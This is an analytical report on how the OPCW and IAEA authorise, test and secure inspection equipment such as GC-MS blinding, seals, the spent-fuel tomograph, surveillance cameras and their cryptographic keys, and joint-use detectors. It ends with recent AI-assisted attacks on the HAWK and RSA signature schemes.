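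The lack of a blinded mode matters little when inspectors investigate a chemical attack, as they did in Syria with some of the OPCW's infrared and laser instruments. Officials at a commercial plant, however, would have good grounds to object to it.

### What blinding costs the inspector

The most obvious drawback is that inspectors can miss a chemical that is not in the library. Mogl estimates that the definitions in Schedule 1 cover more than 270,000 possible nerve agents, and that a single entry in Schedule 2 covers millions of chemicals. The OPCW's database had data on about 5,000 chemicals in 2014. Even if all of them had been nerve agents, the library would have covered less than 2% of those possible under Schedule 1.

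A library of 5,000 chemicals can easily include the few that governments have stockpiled as weapons, which is reassuring about old weapons programmes. But a state that wanted to hide a new programme from inspectors would have good reason to choose a chemical that nobody had stockpiled before.

In open mode, an analyst might still notice such a chemical. Forman and Gregg show the spectra of two nerve agents related to VX that differ only in whether a chain of four carbon atoms is straight or branched. The largest peaks in the two spectra are identical. An analyst who knew this family of chemicals could recognise the pattern even if the library contained neither agent. In blinded mode, the software might report a closely related chemical from the library or report nothing, and the analyst could not examine the other peaks.

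False identifications are the opposite risk, and politically worse, because they could lead to an accusation that a state is making nerve agent. *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis* (Mallard, 2008) searched NIST's general library for unscheduled chemicals whose spectra could be mistaken for those of scheduled ones. Schedule 1 chemicals had the most false matches, mainly in the family that includes sarin.

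Mallard eliminated all the false matches with the sarin family by checking each chemical's retention index as well as its spectrum. The retention index is a standardised measure of how long a chemical takes to pass through the tube. There was too little retention data to be sure of the same result for the family that includes VX.

Mallard compared spectra in databases, so the study shows which mistakes are possible but not how often inspectors make them. The OPCW does not seem to have published a count of errors from real inspections. Blinding probably makes a false match harder to catch, because the library excludes most of the innocent chemicals that might fit better and the analyst has less data to check the result.

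Outside laboratories must meet a stricter standard. To keep their OPCW designation, they have to pass yearly tests that require them to confirm each chemical by at least two techniques. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification* calls a spectral library match only a preliminary identification. The five reserve portions could therefore settle many doubtful results, but sending them away from a commercial plant generally requires the inspected state's agreement. The United States ratified the convention on the condition that no sample leaves its territory for analysis.

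### A requirement that someone can test

Inspectors put seals on sample containers, doors and hatches. The specification requires a seal to "withstand attempts at defeating it", which is nearly useless on its own because every seal withstands some attempts. It also requires that rebuilding a broken seal so that nobody can detect the break take more than 150 hours. This criterion must be "independently verifiable", so a government can have its own specialists try to rebuild a seal and time how long it takes.

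Much of the 2010 list mixes the two styles in this way:

| Subject | Requirement with a test | Requirement without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a seal | More than 150 hours | "highly resistant to tampering" |
| GC-MS sensitivity | Signal ten times the noise from 50 nanograms of malathion | "sufficiently sensitive" |
| GC-MS speed | Ready for use within three hours | "a short repeat-analysis time" |
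| False identifications by a GC-MS | None | "a minimum of false indications" |
| Unauthorised changes to a GC-MS | None | "advisable" to have ways to prevent and detect them |

The sensitivity and speed requirements are vaguely worded, but their numbers make up for it. The two rows without any test concern whether people can believe the instrument's results, and a supplier, the Secretariat and an inspected state are most likely to disagree about those. A better requirement on false identifications might set a maximum number of wrong matches in a fixed set of, say, 1,000 common industrial chemicals. Anyone with the instrument could then run this test.

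The 150-hour criterion does not specify the number of attackers, their skill or their tools, and ten people working in parallel may need much less time than one. It also does not depend on how long the seal will be unattended. A little over six days is a reasonable margin for a sample container during a short inspection, but an attacker has 8,760 hours to work on a seal that stays on a door for a year. For long-term seals, the specification adds only that they must be highly resistant to tampering and survive local conditions such as climate and corrosion.

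The question may now be mostly theoretical for the OPCW. Its October 2025 list marks every fibre-optic seal and anti-fraud label in the two seal categories as no longer in use. The remaining seals are pull-up seals for transport containers, and the list includes no test results for them.

### Buying the same instrument

Member states can buy equipment that meets the specifications, as the 2003 decision requires. The decision's preamble links published specifications to transparency, because the OPCW wanted states to be able to understand what the equipment can do. For example, a government can buy the Agilent GC-MS, download AMDIS for free and have its own chemists find out how much the two reveal about a local factory's products before any inspector arrives.

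The machine a government buys will differ slightly from the one the inspectors use. The OPCW has had all its chromatographs of one model modified for a quicker helium connection, which is easy enough to inspect. The blinding software is a more serious difference, because it matters more to confidentiality than anything Agilent sells. This software is the OPCW's own, and a government needs the OPCW's cooperation to examine it, so a right to buy the hardware does not replace a right to see the actual equipment.

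A government that plans to cheat can also buy the same model and run the same program. It can then test a forbidden product, changing it or hiding it among other chemicals until the software no longer finds it. The Validation Group's reports list the chemicals it recommends for the database, which helps anyone looking for one that is missing.

How much this access helps a cheat depends on the safeguard. A digital signature remains secure even if an adversary owns the same device, provided that the private key stays secret. A limited library is weaker, because an adversary needs to know only what is missing from it. Keeping its contents secret would help little, since the governments on the Executive Council approve the spectra and any of them might be cheating.

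## How the IAEA authorises a device for inspection use

Safeguards agreements give the IAEA a general right to use its own instruments, and the Secretariat decides when a particular device is ready for routine work. Much less is publicly known about this decision, called authorisation for inspection use, than about the OPCW's procedure.

### The legal right to use instruments

Comprehensive safeguards agreements are modelled on INFCIRC/153, an IAEA text from the early 1970s. Paragraph 74 entitles inspectors to measure nuclear material independently, to use surveillance and containment measures such as cameras and seals, and to "use other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". Under paragraph 75(d), the IAEA can "arrange to use its own equipment for independent measurement and surveillance".

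The IAEA's general right to use its equipment does not extend to installing it. Paragraph 75(d) allows installation only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", and paragraph 75(e) sets the same condition for seals. Subsidiary arrangements are detailed documents in which the IAEA and a state settle how to carry out their agreement. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) counts them as part of the legal basis for safeguards. An inspector can therefore bring a hand-held detector into a plant under the general right, after making practical arrangements, but needs the state's specific agreement to install a camera there.

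Paragraph 74 does not specify whom the IAEA must convince that a method is feasible. Neither paragraph mentions the Board of Governors or sets a technical standard, so the Secretariat chooses the technology, the model and how to test them. Under paragraph 9, the IAEA needs a state's consent to the inspectors it designates for that state, but the model text gives the state no similar right to refuse a type of detector.

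The Additional Protocol, a separate, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, is stricter about new techniques. Article 6 of the model protocol, INFCIRC/540, lists what inspectors may do at these places, including visual observation, environmental sampling and the use of radiation detectors. For most locations, they may use a further technique only if it is technically feasible, the Board of Governors has agreed to its use, and the IAEA has consulted the state. Article 9 also requires Board approval and consultation with the state before the IAEA collects environmental samples across a wide area to look for undeclared nuclear work.

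The Board's role under the protocol therefore depends on how the Secretariat classifies an instrument. A better gamma-ray detector is still a radiation detector, so it needs no vote. A Raman spectrometer, which identifies a chemical by the way it scatters laser light, is harder to classify. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) records that three portable instruments for identifying non-radioactive substances, one of them a palm-sized Raman device, were authorised in 2020–2021. It does not mention the Board. Inspectors can use such a device in an ordinary inspection under paragraph 74. It seems less clear whether they can use it without the Board's agreement at a place they visit only under the protocol.

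### The evidence a device needs

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes authorisation as an established quality assurance procedure for both equipment and software. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that has long worked on safeguards equipment, gives a fuller account. According to Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, the IAEA has to be satisfied on four points:

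1. The device meets the user requirements, and the IAEA has fully characterised how it performs.
2. Specialists have assessed its vulnerabilities, data security, usability and expected reliability.
3. The user documentation is ready.
4. The IAEA has identified training needs and dealt with them.

The source is a May 2015 IAEA document on equipment authorisation. No copy appears in web searches, but the IAEA does not necessarily keep it secret.

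**User requirement.** For measuring instruments, the requirement usually concerns how much missing material inspectors have to notice. A gross defect is a missing item, such as a whole fuel assembly. A partial defect is a missing fraction of an item, which inspectors look for with instruments accurate to a few per cent. Only laboratory analysis of samples is accurate enough to reveal the removal of tiny amounts over a long time.

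The IAEA rejects most of the technologies it considers before developing them. Its Technology Foresight programme, which looks for useful inventions in other fields, identified over 400 technologies in five years and kept about 5% for development, which led to 22 authorised instruments. Since 5% of 400 is 20, the IAEA seems to have authorised nearly everything it chose to develop, although the figures are rounded and may not cover exactly the same projects.

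The programme selects technologies according to whether they work, solve a safeguards problem, suit verification, are convenient for inspectors and face obstacles to deployment. Neither these criteria nor the four points in the Sandia account include how much a device might reveal about a plant, whereas the OPCW's specifications limit disclosure.

**Performance and environmental tests.** Before installing a system that will run unattended, the IAEA typically runs it at headquarters for 90 days, about as long as it will later run between inspectors' visits. If it runs without a failure, it is ready for installation. The test is good at finding weak components and wrong settings, but it could miss malicious code written to stay inactive until the device detects particular GPS coordinates or a Bluetooth signal at the plant.

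Nuclear plants also expose electronics to radiation. The US support programme modelled and tested how radiation affects the IAEA's current surveillance cameras, and this work led to a neutron shield for the cameras' memory cards. (Governments use support programmes to give the IAEA equipment, experts and money beyond its regular budget.)

**Vulnerability assessment.** An independent team looks for ways to defeat the device. According to Haddal and colleagues, this team comes from a different support programme from the one developing the technology. The separation matters because developers tend to test whether their device works as intended, and may not think of attacks they failed to design against.

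The team assumes it faces a "National Level Threat", which *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes as an opponent that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. This opponent can probably get a copy of the system to practise on, and it can make exact counterfeits of any enclosure it damages. It may know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. It can also leave the device alone and instead add shielding or a radioactive source to the item being measured.

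One assessment examined how a recording module for analogue cameras detects tampering with the camera's cable. The module sends a signal along the cable and measures the reflections, which change if someone tampers with it. The US support programme completed the assessment in 2020. In January 2022 the IAEA had not yet evaluated the results, and it did not expect its review software to be able to check the cable data routinely until mid-2023.

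**Field test, documentation and training.** The IAEA tests prototypes at working nuclear facilities to see whether inspectors can use them and whether the devices interfere with the operator's work. The operator's concerns can change the design. For example, the operator of a spent fuel pond will care what a floating inspection robot does if its motor fails above the fuel. The developers of one such robot redesigned its hardware around passive safety after several rounds of review by safety authorities and facility operators.

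**Decision.** The published accounts do not seem to identify who signs an authorisation. The May 2015 document came from the Division of Scientific and Technical Services in the Department of Safeguards. That division also runs many of the IAEA's plans for developing equipment. It may well separate development from authorisation internally. If it does not, the outside vulnerability team is the main check on any bias towards its own projects.

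The Deputy Director General who heads the department takes some comparable decisions, such as approving arrangements for sharing equipment with a facility operator and the safeguards approach for the new shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chornobyl. He may therefore also approve new types of device, but this is a guess.

### Authorised for what?

An authorisation covers a particular use, so "authorised" on its own can mislead. The IAEA does not seem to have published a formal list of categories, but its 2022 programme shows at least three kinds of limit:

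| Equipment | Position in January 2022 |
|---|---|
| New Cherenkov viewer, which records the faint glow of spent fuel under water | Authorised for gross defects; the IAEA was still studying whether it could detect partial defects |
| Software for reviewing surveillance images | Authorised for use at headquarters, but not on inspectors' portable computers in the field |
| Laser curtain, which detects movement into a closed area | "Provisionally authorized"; installed at Argentina's Atucha-1 plant and under test in Belgium and Germany |
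| Gamma-ray scanner for containers of nuclear waste | Not yet authorised, about five years after delivery |

An inspector who used the new Cherenkov viewer to conclude that no assembly had lost a third of its fuel would exceed the limits of the IAEA's authorisation, even if the device had passed every test.

The IAEA also does a final check of individual installations. At Chornobyl, it planned to test and adjust the equipment at the new shelter before authorising its use there, even though inspectors had used some of the same equipment at the old shelter for years.

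### The tomograph for spent fuel

A nuclear fuel assembly is a bundle of long rods, or pins. A state that wanted plutonium could replace some pins in a spent assembly with dummies, and the assembly would look much the same from above. The IAEA's criteria called for a method that could detect the loss or replacement of at least half the nuclear material in an assembly, but for a long time inspectors had none.

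The passive gamma emission tomograph, or PGET, produces a cross-sectional image of a fuel assembly. Inspectors lower the assembly into the ring-shaped device under water. Two banks of detectors rotate around it behind narrow slits, so each detector receives gamma rays from only one direction at a time. A computer combines the readings into the image. A missing fuel pin, or a dummy that gives off no gamma rays, shows up as a gap.

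*A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014) reports that, by October of that year, the prototype could detect a single missing or substituted pin in two types of assembly, one from boiling-water reactors and the other from the Soviet-designed VVER-440. A VVER-440 assembly has 126 fuel pins, so one pin is less than 1% of the fuel, compared with the 50% in the IAEA's original requirement.

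*Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Using Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* (White, Mayorov et al., November 2018) reported that the IAEA had authorised the PGET device for inspections. The paper does not give the date of the decision, but the task that produced the prototype began in 2004, so authorisation came at most 14 years later.

The evidence came from four visits to spent fuel ponds in Finland and Sweden:

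| Measure | Result reported by November 2018 |
|---|---|
| Fuel types | VVER-440, boiling-water and pressurised-water reactor assemblies |
| Burnup, the energy the fuel had produced | 5.7 to 57.8 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium |
| Time since the fuel left the reactor | 1.9 to 26.6 years |
| Measurement time | Five minutes |
| Missing or replaced pins | Detected in every fuel type tested; single pins "in many cases" |

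The range is impressive because burnup and cooling time both affect how much gamma radiation a pin gives off. The tomograph can also check an assembly inside a closed container, which the IAEA says its Cherenkov viewers cannot do.

White and colleagues do not report how many assemblies they measured or how often the device raised a false alarm, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the case for authorisation was. False alarms matter because a claim that fuel is missing is a serious accusation. The centre of an assembly is also difficult to image, since the outer pins absorb much of the radiation from the inner ones. *Improved Passive Gamma Emission Tomography image quality in the central region*, which uses Finnish measurements from 2017 to 2021, shows that researchers were still working on this problem after authorisation.

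The IAEA intends to use the tomograph with other instruments because scanning a small sample can miss pins removed from only a few assemblies. Suppose a pond holds 1,000 assemblies, inspectors scan five at random and the tomograph never misses a removed pin. If the state has taken a few pins from half the assemblies, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If it has taken many pins from only 20 assemblies, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Scanning the whole pond would take 100 hours, at five minutes to measure each assembly and one to analyse the result, not counting the time needed to move the fuel. White and colleagues therefore pair the tomograph with a Cherenkov viewer, which gives inspectors a good chance of finding the larger defects.

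### Changes after authorisation

A camera may stay in service for a decade or more, and its software and parts will change during that time. The IAEA does not seem to have published a general rule on which changes require new tests. Haddal and colleagues, who are outside specialists, recommend another vulnerability assessment after any modification and before the device goes back into use. They do not describe this as an IAEA requirement.

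In practice, the IAEA runs new tests when it wants to use a device in a new way. For example, to let the tomograph run without an inspector present, it planned to add security measures, build a test bench in the laboratory and then check the device for six months in a facility, probably in Finland. The surveillance review software needed extra features and field tests before the IAEA would seek authorisation to use it on portable computers. The IAEA also field-tested an upgraded laser curtain in 2021.

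It is less clear how authorisation works when the device changes but its use stays the same. The surveillance cameras receive firmware updates through the German support programme, partly to fix faults found in the field and partly to keep up with changes in the IAEA's system for managing cryptographic keys. In early 2022, the IAEA was also about to fit some 250 of the new neutron shields. A shield around a memory card probably needs little more than a check that it fits and does no harm. A firmware update could alter anything the camera does, including how it signs its pictures, so it deserves much closer examination even though the camera would look the same.

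A more substantial change concerns the Fast Neutron Coincidence Collar, an instrument for checking fresh fuel. The IAEA had authorised it for use with a radioactive source that fires neutrons into the fuel. Nobody makes strong enough sources any more, so the IAEA bought an electrical neutron generator, which should cut the measurement from minutes to seconds. The generator's neutrons have different energies from those of the old source, so the IAEA will at least have to recalibrate the instrument. The IAEA's plan lists authorisation as a goal for the waste scanner but not for the modified collar. The IAEA may take the collar's authorisation for granted, or it may regard the collar as already authorised.

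The IAEA has to know exactly what software it is changing. A compiled program is enough to run an instrument, but without the source code it is hard to tell what an update has changed. In 2022 the IAEA planned to obtain the latest source code for three programs used with its On-Line Enrichment Monitor, which measures uranium gas in enrichment plants, and to pay an outside organisation for stable versions.

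Haddal and colleagues suggest obtaining the reference hash used to check software through a different channel from the software itself, such as the post or telephone. They also advise against returning devices to the supplier for repair where possible, since someone could modify the hardware there. For equipment that the IAEA shares with an operator, Tolk and Zendel state that the IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch itself.

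The OPCW notifies its members when a laptop's appearance changes slightly. The IAEA does not seem to send a similar notice when a camera's firmware changes, although that could matter far more to the state where the camera is installed.

### Who benefits from discretion

The record gives little support to the argument that leaving authorisation to the Secretariat is faster. The three portable chemical instruments came out of a technical workshop in 2014 and were authorised in 2020–2021. The new Cherenkov viewer began with a public competition in 2016 and had been authorised by January 2022. Haddal and colleagues write that authorisation often takes several years, long enough for a design to fall behind current security threats. At the OPCW, the temperature logger, a far simpler device, took less than 17 months even though it needed a vote of the whole membership.

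A Board vote would presumably come on top of the tests and make authorisation even slower. But most of the time goes to testing, repairs and finding facilities willing to host trials, which the Secretariat would have to do under any system.

The argument from technical judgement is much better. Thirty-five governments would struggle to decide whether a tomograph's images are good enough, and some would vote according to whose fuel it would examine. There is also a security reason to keep the details from them. The vulnerability team assumes that the attacker is a state, and every member of the Board is a state, so sending them a list of a camera's unrepaired weaknesses would make cheating much easier for any member that wanted to.

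This justifies keeping the assessments confidential, but not the rest of the procedure. If the assumed attacker already knows everything about a device except its passwords and keys, the IAEA would lose little by publishing who authorises equipment, what evidence they require, and which uses each authorisation covers. A state about to receive a new camera could then at least tell which tests it had passed. At present the state has to rely largely on the IAEA's word, and Iran's demands after Karaj show that a state may not accept that word in a crisis.

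The more serious objection is that the IAEA depends on a few governments. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes improvements to the agency's capabilities as "evermore dependent" on voluntary contributions of money, equipment and expertise. The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections. For 2022–2023, the unfunded part of the safeguards programme was €69.1 million, up from €45.7 million four years earlier.

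The IAEA lists 24 support programmes, run by 23 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Russia and China as well as Western states, but not Iran. In 2022, neither Russia's nor China's programme was among the 16 supporting Technology Foresight, which produced the 22 new instruments.

A state that supplies an inspection device could build a hidden function into it before it goes to a rival's nuclear plant, or learn how to defeat it when inspectors use it at home. The tomograph's field trials took place in Finland and Sweden, whose spent fuel the IAEA has to verify, so some inspected states know the instrument far better than others. Nothing suggests that either country has abused this knowledge, and the IAEA could hardly test the device without using some country's spent fuel.

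The IAEA increasingly tries to buy commercial equipment, which reduces its dependence on governments. Tampering remains a risk because so few customers buy safeguards equipment that an attacker in the supply chain can easily tell which orders are for the IAEA.

Requiring a different support programme to assess vulnerabilities helps, but the two programmes can belong to close allies. A government that distrusts the United States will not be much reassured if a US ally has examined an American device. It would have more confidence in an assessment by Russia or China. But the IAEA would then be giving a list of the device's weaknesses to a government that might one day want to exploit them.

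## Keeping IAEA data trustworthy in a facility the state controls

An IAEA camera can run for three months above a spent fuel pond without an inspector visiting. The facility operator controls the room, the lights, the electricity and often the network that carries the pictures out. The operator may be working with the state whose promises the IAEA is checking.

The IAEA still has to be able to authenticate the camera's data. Tolk and Zendel write that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment, and that without adequate protection "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'".

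### One picture, from the pond to Vienna

The IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), introduced during the 2010s, takes still pictures rather than video. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more (Fournier 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). The IAEA sets the interval well below the shortest time in which someone could remove an item. The agency also wants at least two pictures of any movement, so that inspectors can see its direction. If a crane needs at least 12 minutes to carry a fuel cask out of view, for example, a picture every five minutes is enough.

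The camera's light sensor, critical electronics and secret keys sit together in a tamper-indicating core, where the camera signs each picture before the data travel down any cable. A valid signature therefore rules out any later change to the picture, but it does not prove that the room was bright enough to see anything or that nothing happened between pictures.

The signature also has to cover a time stamp or a running counter, so that no one can pass off old pictures as new ones. A gap in the counter would reveal a missing picture but could not restore it. At Karaj, the IAEA's difficulty was that it could not recover missing pictures.

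The camera then encrypts the picture so that only the IAEA can read it. This protects the plant's secrets from outsiders, but the IAEA also has reasons to keep data from the operator. For example, an attacker who read that a backup battery had failed would know when the device was weakest. Under IAEA policy, a state has the right to know what kind of information leaves its territory, but it cannot check this by reading the encrypted data.

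The camera keeps its own copy of the pictures. An older model could store up to 150,000 pictures on a two-gigabyte card, enough for about 17 months if it took one every five minutes. If the state has not agreed to remote transmission, an inspector collects the recordings during a visit. The signatures show whether anyone has altered the files, but they cannot prevent someone from taking the card.

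If the state has agreed, the data usually travel over the internet through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between a box at the plant and the IAEA. The VPN protects data only after they reach the box, so the IAEA still needs the camera's own signature to detect a picture altered between the camera and the box. Every night the IAEA collects reports on battery levels, faults and signs of tampering. Technicians normally review these daily, but the review can be up to three working days late.

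In Vienna, software checks the signature using the camera's public key. A failed check does not prove tampering, because a damaged file would also fail. Separate review software picks out the pictures in which something moved, and an inspector compares them with the activities the operator declared. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, presents the successor to a review program that inspectors had used for more than two decades and that had become difficult to maintain. With either program, a valid signature does not establish what a genuine picture means, so the operator may still need to explain a crane movement.

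### A real camera looking at a false scene

*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, notes that cryptography cannot detect a photograph placed in front of a camera's lens, because the deception happens before there is any digital data to sign.

One remedy is to install several cameras, each in another's field of view, so that anyone approaching one lens appears in another camera's pictures. In 2011 the IAEA was also developing a laser range finder for its older cameras, presumably to detect a photograph held up to the lens, which would be much closer than the far wall.

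Baldwin and colleagues tried a third remedy on a camera that sits about two metres behind its front optics. Only mirrors need to go into a radioactive room, while the electronics stay outside, but this adds two metres of optical path that someone could interfere with. The team therefore proposed shining spots of coloured light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking the pictures for that pattern, which an old recording would not contain.

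In a laboratory mock-up, a blue spot was visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room. The team had not yet automated the search for the spots or synchronised the lights with the camera, so the test showed that the light reaches the scene, but not how often the method would detect a deception.

### Where the keys come from

Besides protecting the private key, the IAEA has to make sure that the public key it holds belongs to the device. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes how Sandia National Laboratories handled this in four generations of a battery-powered monitor that reports when someone opens a container. The IAEA listed the first generation among its new technologies in 2011.

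| Generation | Signing key | Encryption key | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff load a secret that the device shares with the inspectors | Staff load a second shared secret | Copies exist outside the device, where someone could steal them |
| 2 | The device generates its own private key | As in generation 1 | Someone on the network could substitute a false public key |
| 3 | As in generation 2, but the inspectors sign the public key in advance | As in generation 1 | Copies of the encryption key still exist outside the device |
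| 4 | As in generation 3 | The device and the inspectors' computer create it together and can change it at any time | The inspectors must protect the key they use to sign other keys |

The first generation used shared secrets, which need less computing power, so the battery lasts longer, and allow simpler electronics that are easier to inspect for hidden features. But anyone who holds a shared secret, including the inspectors, can produce valid data. A state facing an accusation could therefore claim that the IAEA had forged the evidence. That claim is harder to make if the data is signed with a private key that has never left the device.

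In the third generation, the inspectors sign public keys with a separate device called a signing authority. During set-up, for example at headquarters, the monitor generates a key pair and the authority signs the public key. Later, at the plant, the monitor sends its public key and the signature over the operator's network. The operator could substitute another key but could not forge the authority's signature on it. However, a thief who obtained the authority's private key could sign keys for any number of counterfeit monitors.

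The fourth generation also protects old messages. The monitor agrees on an encryption key using temporary keys, which it then discards. An adversary who recorded years of traffic and later extracted the monitor's permanent private key still could not read the recordings. Sandia aimed to have its camera, motion detector and door switch doing the same by the end of 2016.

If the Sandia monitor detects an attempt to open it, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key that the inspectors will recognise. The IAEA's electronic seal also erases its keys, and has an emergency battery that lasts about ten years so that it always has enough power to do so. If a fault triggers a false alarm and the device wipes its keys, it cannot produce data that the IAEA can authenticate until someone sets it up again.

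### Seals on housings and cables

Tolk and Zendel want tamper-indicating enclosures around the sensors and data cables as well as the electronics. They also want these enclosures to have as little surface area as possible, because inspectors have to examine all of it.

The On-Line Enrichment Monitor, which the IAEA first used at Natanz in Iran in January 2016, follows this approach. Fournier describes sealed boxes joined by special tubing, with paint that reveals tampering. The IAEA's electronic seal checks its fibre-optic loop with a pulse of light about eight times a second. Operators may attach this seal themselves if an IAEA inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it.

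The IAEA does not seem to publish its vulnerability assessments, so most of the public evidence on weaknesses comes from critics and developers. An Acronym Institute article criticizes the IAEA for adopting two seals developed for domestic American use, the metal cap seal and the T-1 electronic seal. Staff at US laboratories said the seals had been modified first, but the article calls the changes "very minor". The criticism matters because an IAEA seal may have to resist a government with its own laboratories, while a domestic seal mainly has to expose a dishonest employee.

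The IAEA's plans suggest it also saw room for improvement. In 2011 it was verifying about 20,000 metal cap seals a year, and staff identified each one by comparing scratches and solder marks by eye. It had a programme to make the seals harder to counterfeit and to detect damage to their wires. By 2016, inspectors were also using about 2,000 fibre-optic seals a year, typically alongside metal ones.

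Other published results are more favourable. By 2011, independent assessors had examined the IAEA's VPN at several sites and concluded that it appeared properly configured. They also found critical systems appropriately isolated from the internet. These findings do not cover the cameras or seals connected to the network.

The IAEA often monitors hard-to-reach material with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, chosen so that no single fault or method of tampering would defeat both. This is probably its best protection against weaknesses that the assessors missed.

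### Sharing equipment with the operator

Joint-use equipment provides data both to the IAEA and to the operator or a state or regional authority. An automated plant may need expensive detectors deep inside its machinery, where there may be little room for two sets. Sharing saves money, reduces workers' exposure to radiation and makes inspections less burdensome. It can also give the IAEA data that it could not easily get with its own equipment. Paragraph 31 of INFCIRC/153 encourages the IAEA to avoid duplicating the state's own accounting and control work. Whitlock (2024) adds that sharing is easier if designers plan for inspections before construction.

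The operator's access to the data creates a new risk because every measurement has some error. Suppose a container holds about 1,000 grams of plutonium, the detector has a standard error of 10 grams, and the IAEA questions any declaration more than 20 grams from its own reading. If an operator overstates the contents of each container by 10 grams without seeing the readings, the IAEA will question about one declaration in six. Over 20 containers, the chance that it questions at least one is about 97%.

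An operator who sees each reading before making a declaration can declare 10 grams more than the reading without being questioned. The IAEA could still find the pattern by comparing totals, but it would lose the check on individual containers.

Tolk and Zendel therefore recommend that the IAEA share data only after the operator has made its declaration. In 2009 the IAEA introduced an automated system that releases the agreed data only after the operator or state authority has sent an encrypted declaration and the system has checked it. Tolk and Zendel also count any unencrypted data outside a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared, regardless of the agreement's terms.

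Joint use requires a separate analysis beyond the ordinary vulnerability assessment of a device. Tolk and Zendel require this analysis to cover the whole system as the partners will use it, since a detector that is secure in an IAEA cabinet may not be secure once a cable connects it to the operator's computer. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards must then approve each arrangement. Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, equipment is also authorised for a particular case of joint use, so approval at one plant does not automatically cover a different arrangement at another.

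Operators do not always like sharing equipment with the IAEA. They cannot open it without the IAEA present, which could delay repairs, and they may have to wait for data or never receive some of it. Tolk and Zendel report that frustrated partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them, and answer that such trust would often let the partner alter the equipment or the data, and would require a directive from the Director General.

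### One detector with two sets of electronics

*Data Splitter for Joint Use with Oversight Agencies*, by DeRoller, Poland and Chapman, describes a shared detector that estimates the amount of fissionable material by counting neutrons that arrive close together. The detector sends an electrical pulse for each neutron it registers, and the operator and the IAEA analyse the pulses with separate electronics.

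Under the existing procedure, the operator measured an item, unplugged the cables and connected them to the IAEA's electronics for a second measurement. This wore out the cables. The IAEA also had to trust that the operator had left the same item in the detector.

The new device splits the signal before it reaches either party's electronics, so both can use the same measurement. It passes the signal to each output as light, which isolates the two outputs from each other. An ordinary T-shaped connector would also split the signal, but it would leave the two sides electrically connected, so the operator's equipment could affect the IAEA's count.

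Suppose the detector produces 100,000 pulses during a measurement and equipment on the operator's side suppresses 5,000 of them. With the splitter, the operator's count falls to 95,000 but the IAEA still counts 100,000. DeRoller and colleagues tried to remove pulses from the IAEA's output by interfering with the operator's side, and failed.

The device was only a demonstration, and its developers acknowledge that the cables into it and out to the IAEA's electronics were unprotected. The splitter also cannot confirm which item is in the detector. A system for routine use would probably need sealed cables or a detector that signs its own data, and perhaps a camera to monitor the item.

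The splitter also lets the operator work out the IAEA's result before making a declaration, because both sides receive the same pulses at the same moment. The joint-use arrangement would have to require the operator to declare the item before the measurement starts, since better electronics would not prevent this.

A similar device can copy digital data from the operator's own instruments. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, the inspector needs a secure, true and complete copy, and the operator needs assurance that the copying poses no unacceptable risk to the plant. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report an extended trial with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, at the Springfields fuel plant in Britain. They present the copied data as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments, useful mainly for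 explaining anomalies.

### Cryptography that the IAEA can replace

Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, date the NGSS technology to about 2007 and its first field use to 2010. They expected the IAEA to need new cameras from 2025, each of which should run for at least ten years after installation. The signature scheme chosen for such a camera would therefore have to withstand any mathematical attacks discovered by the late 2030s.

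Two results from 2026 show how risky that bet is, although neither involved IAEA equipment. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model working with one researcher had effectively halved HAWK's key strength in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million.

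Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process the day after Anthropic's announcement. If a manufacturer had built HAWK permanently into a camera's chip, the camera would have needed a new chip.

The second result concerns RSA, a much older scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents had also reduced the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit keys.

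RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record. Switching to longer keys could therefore make a device with short RSA keys much more secure, whereas HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of their keys just to regain the strength they had claimed.

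Hash functions can also become insecure as new attacks are found. In 2017, Haddal and colleagues advised against using the common function SHA-1 to check safeguards software, because a recent attack had produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

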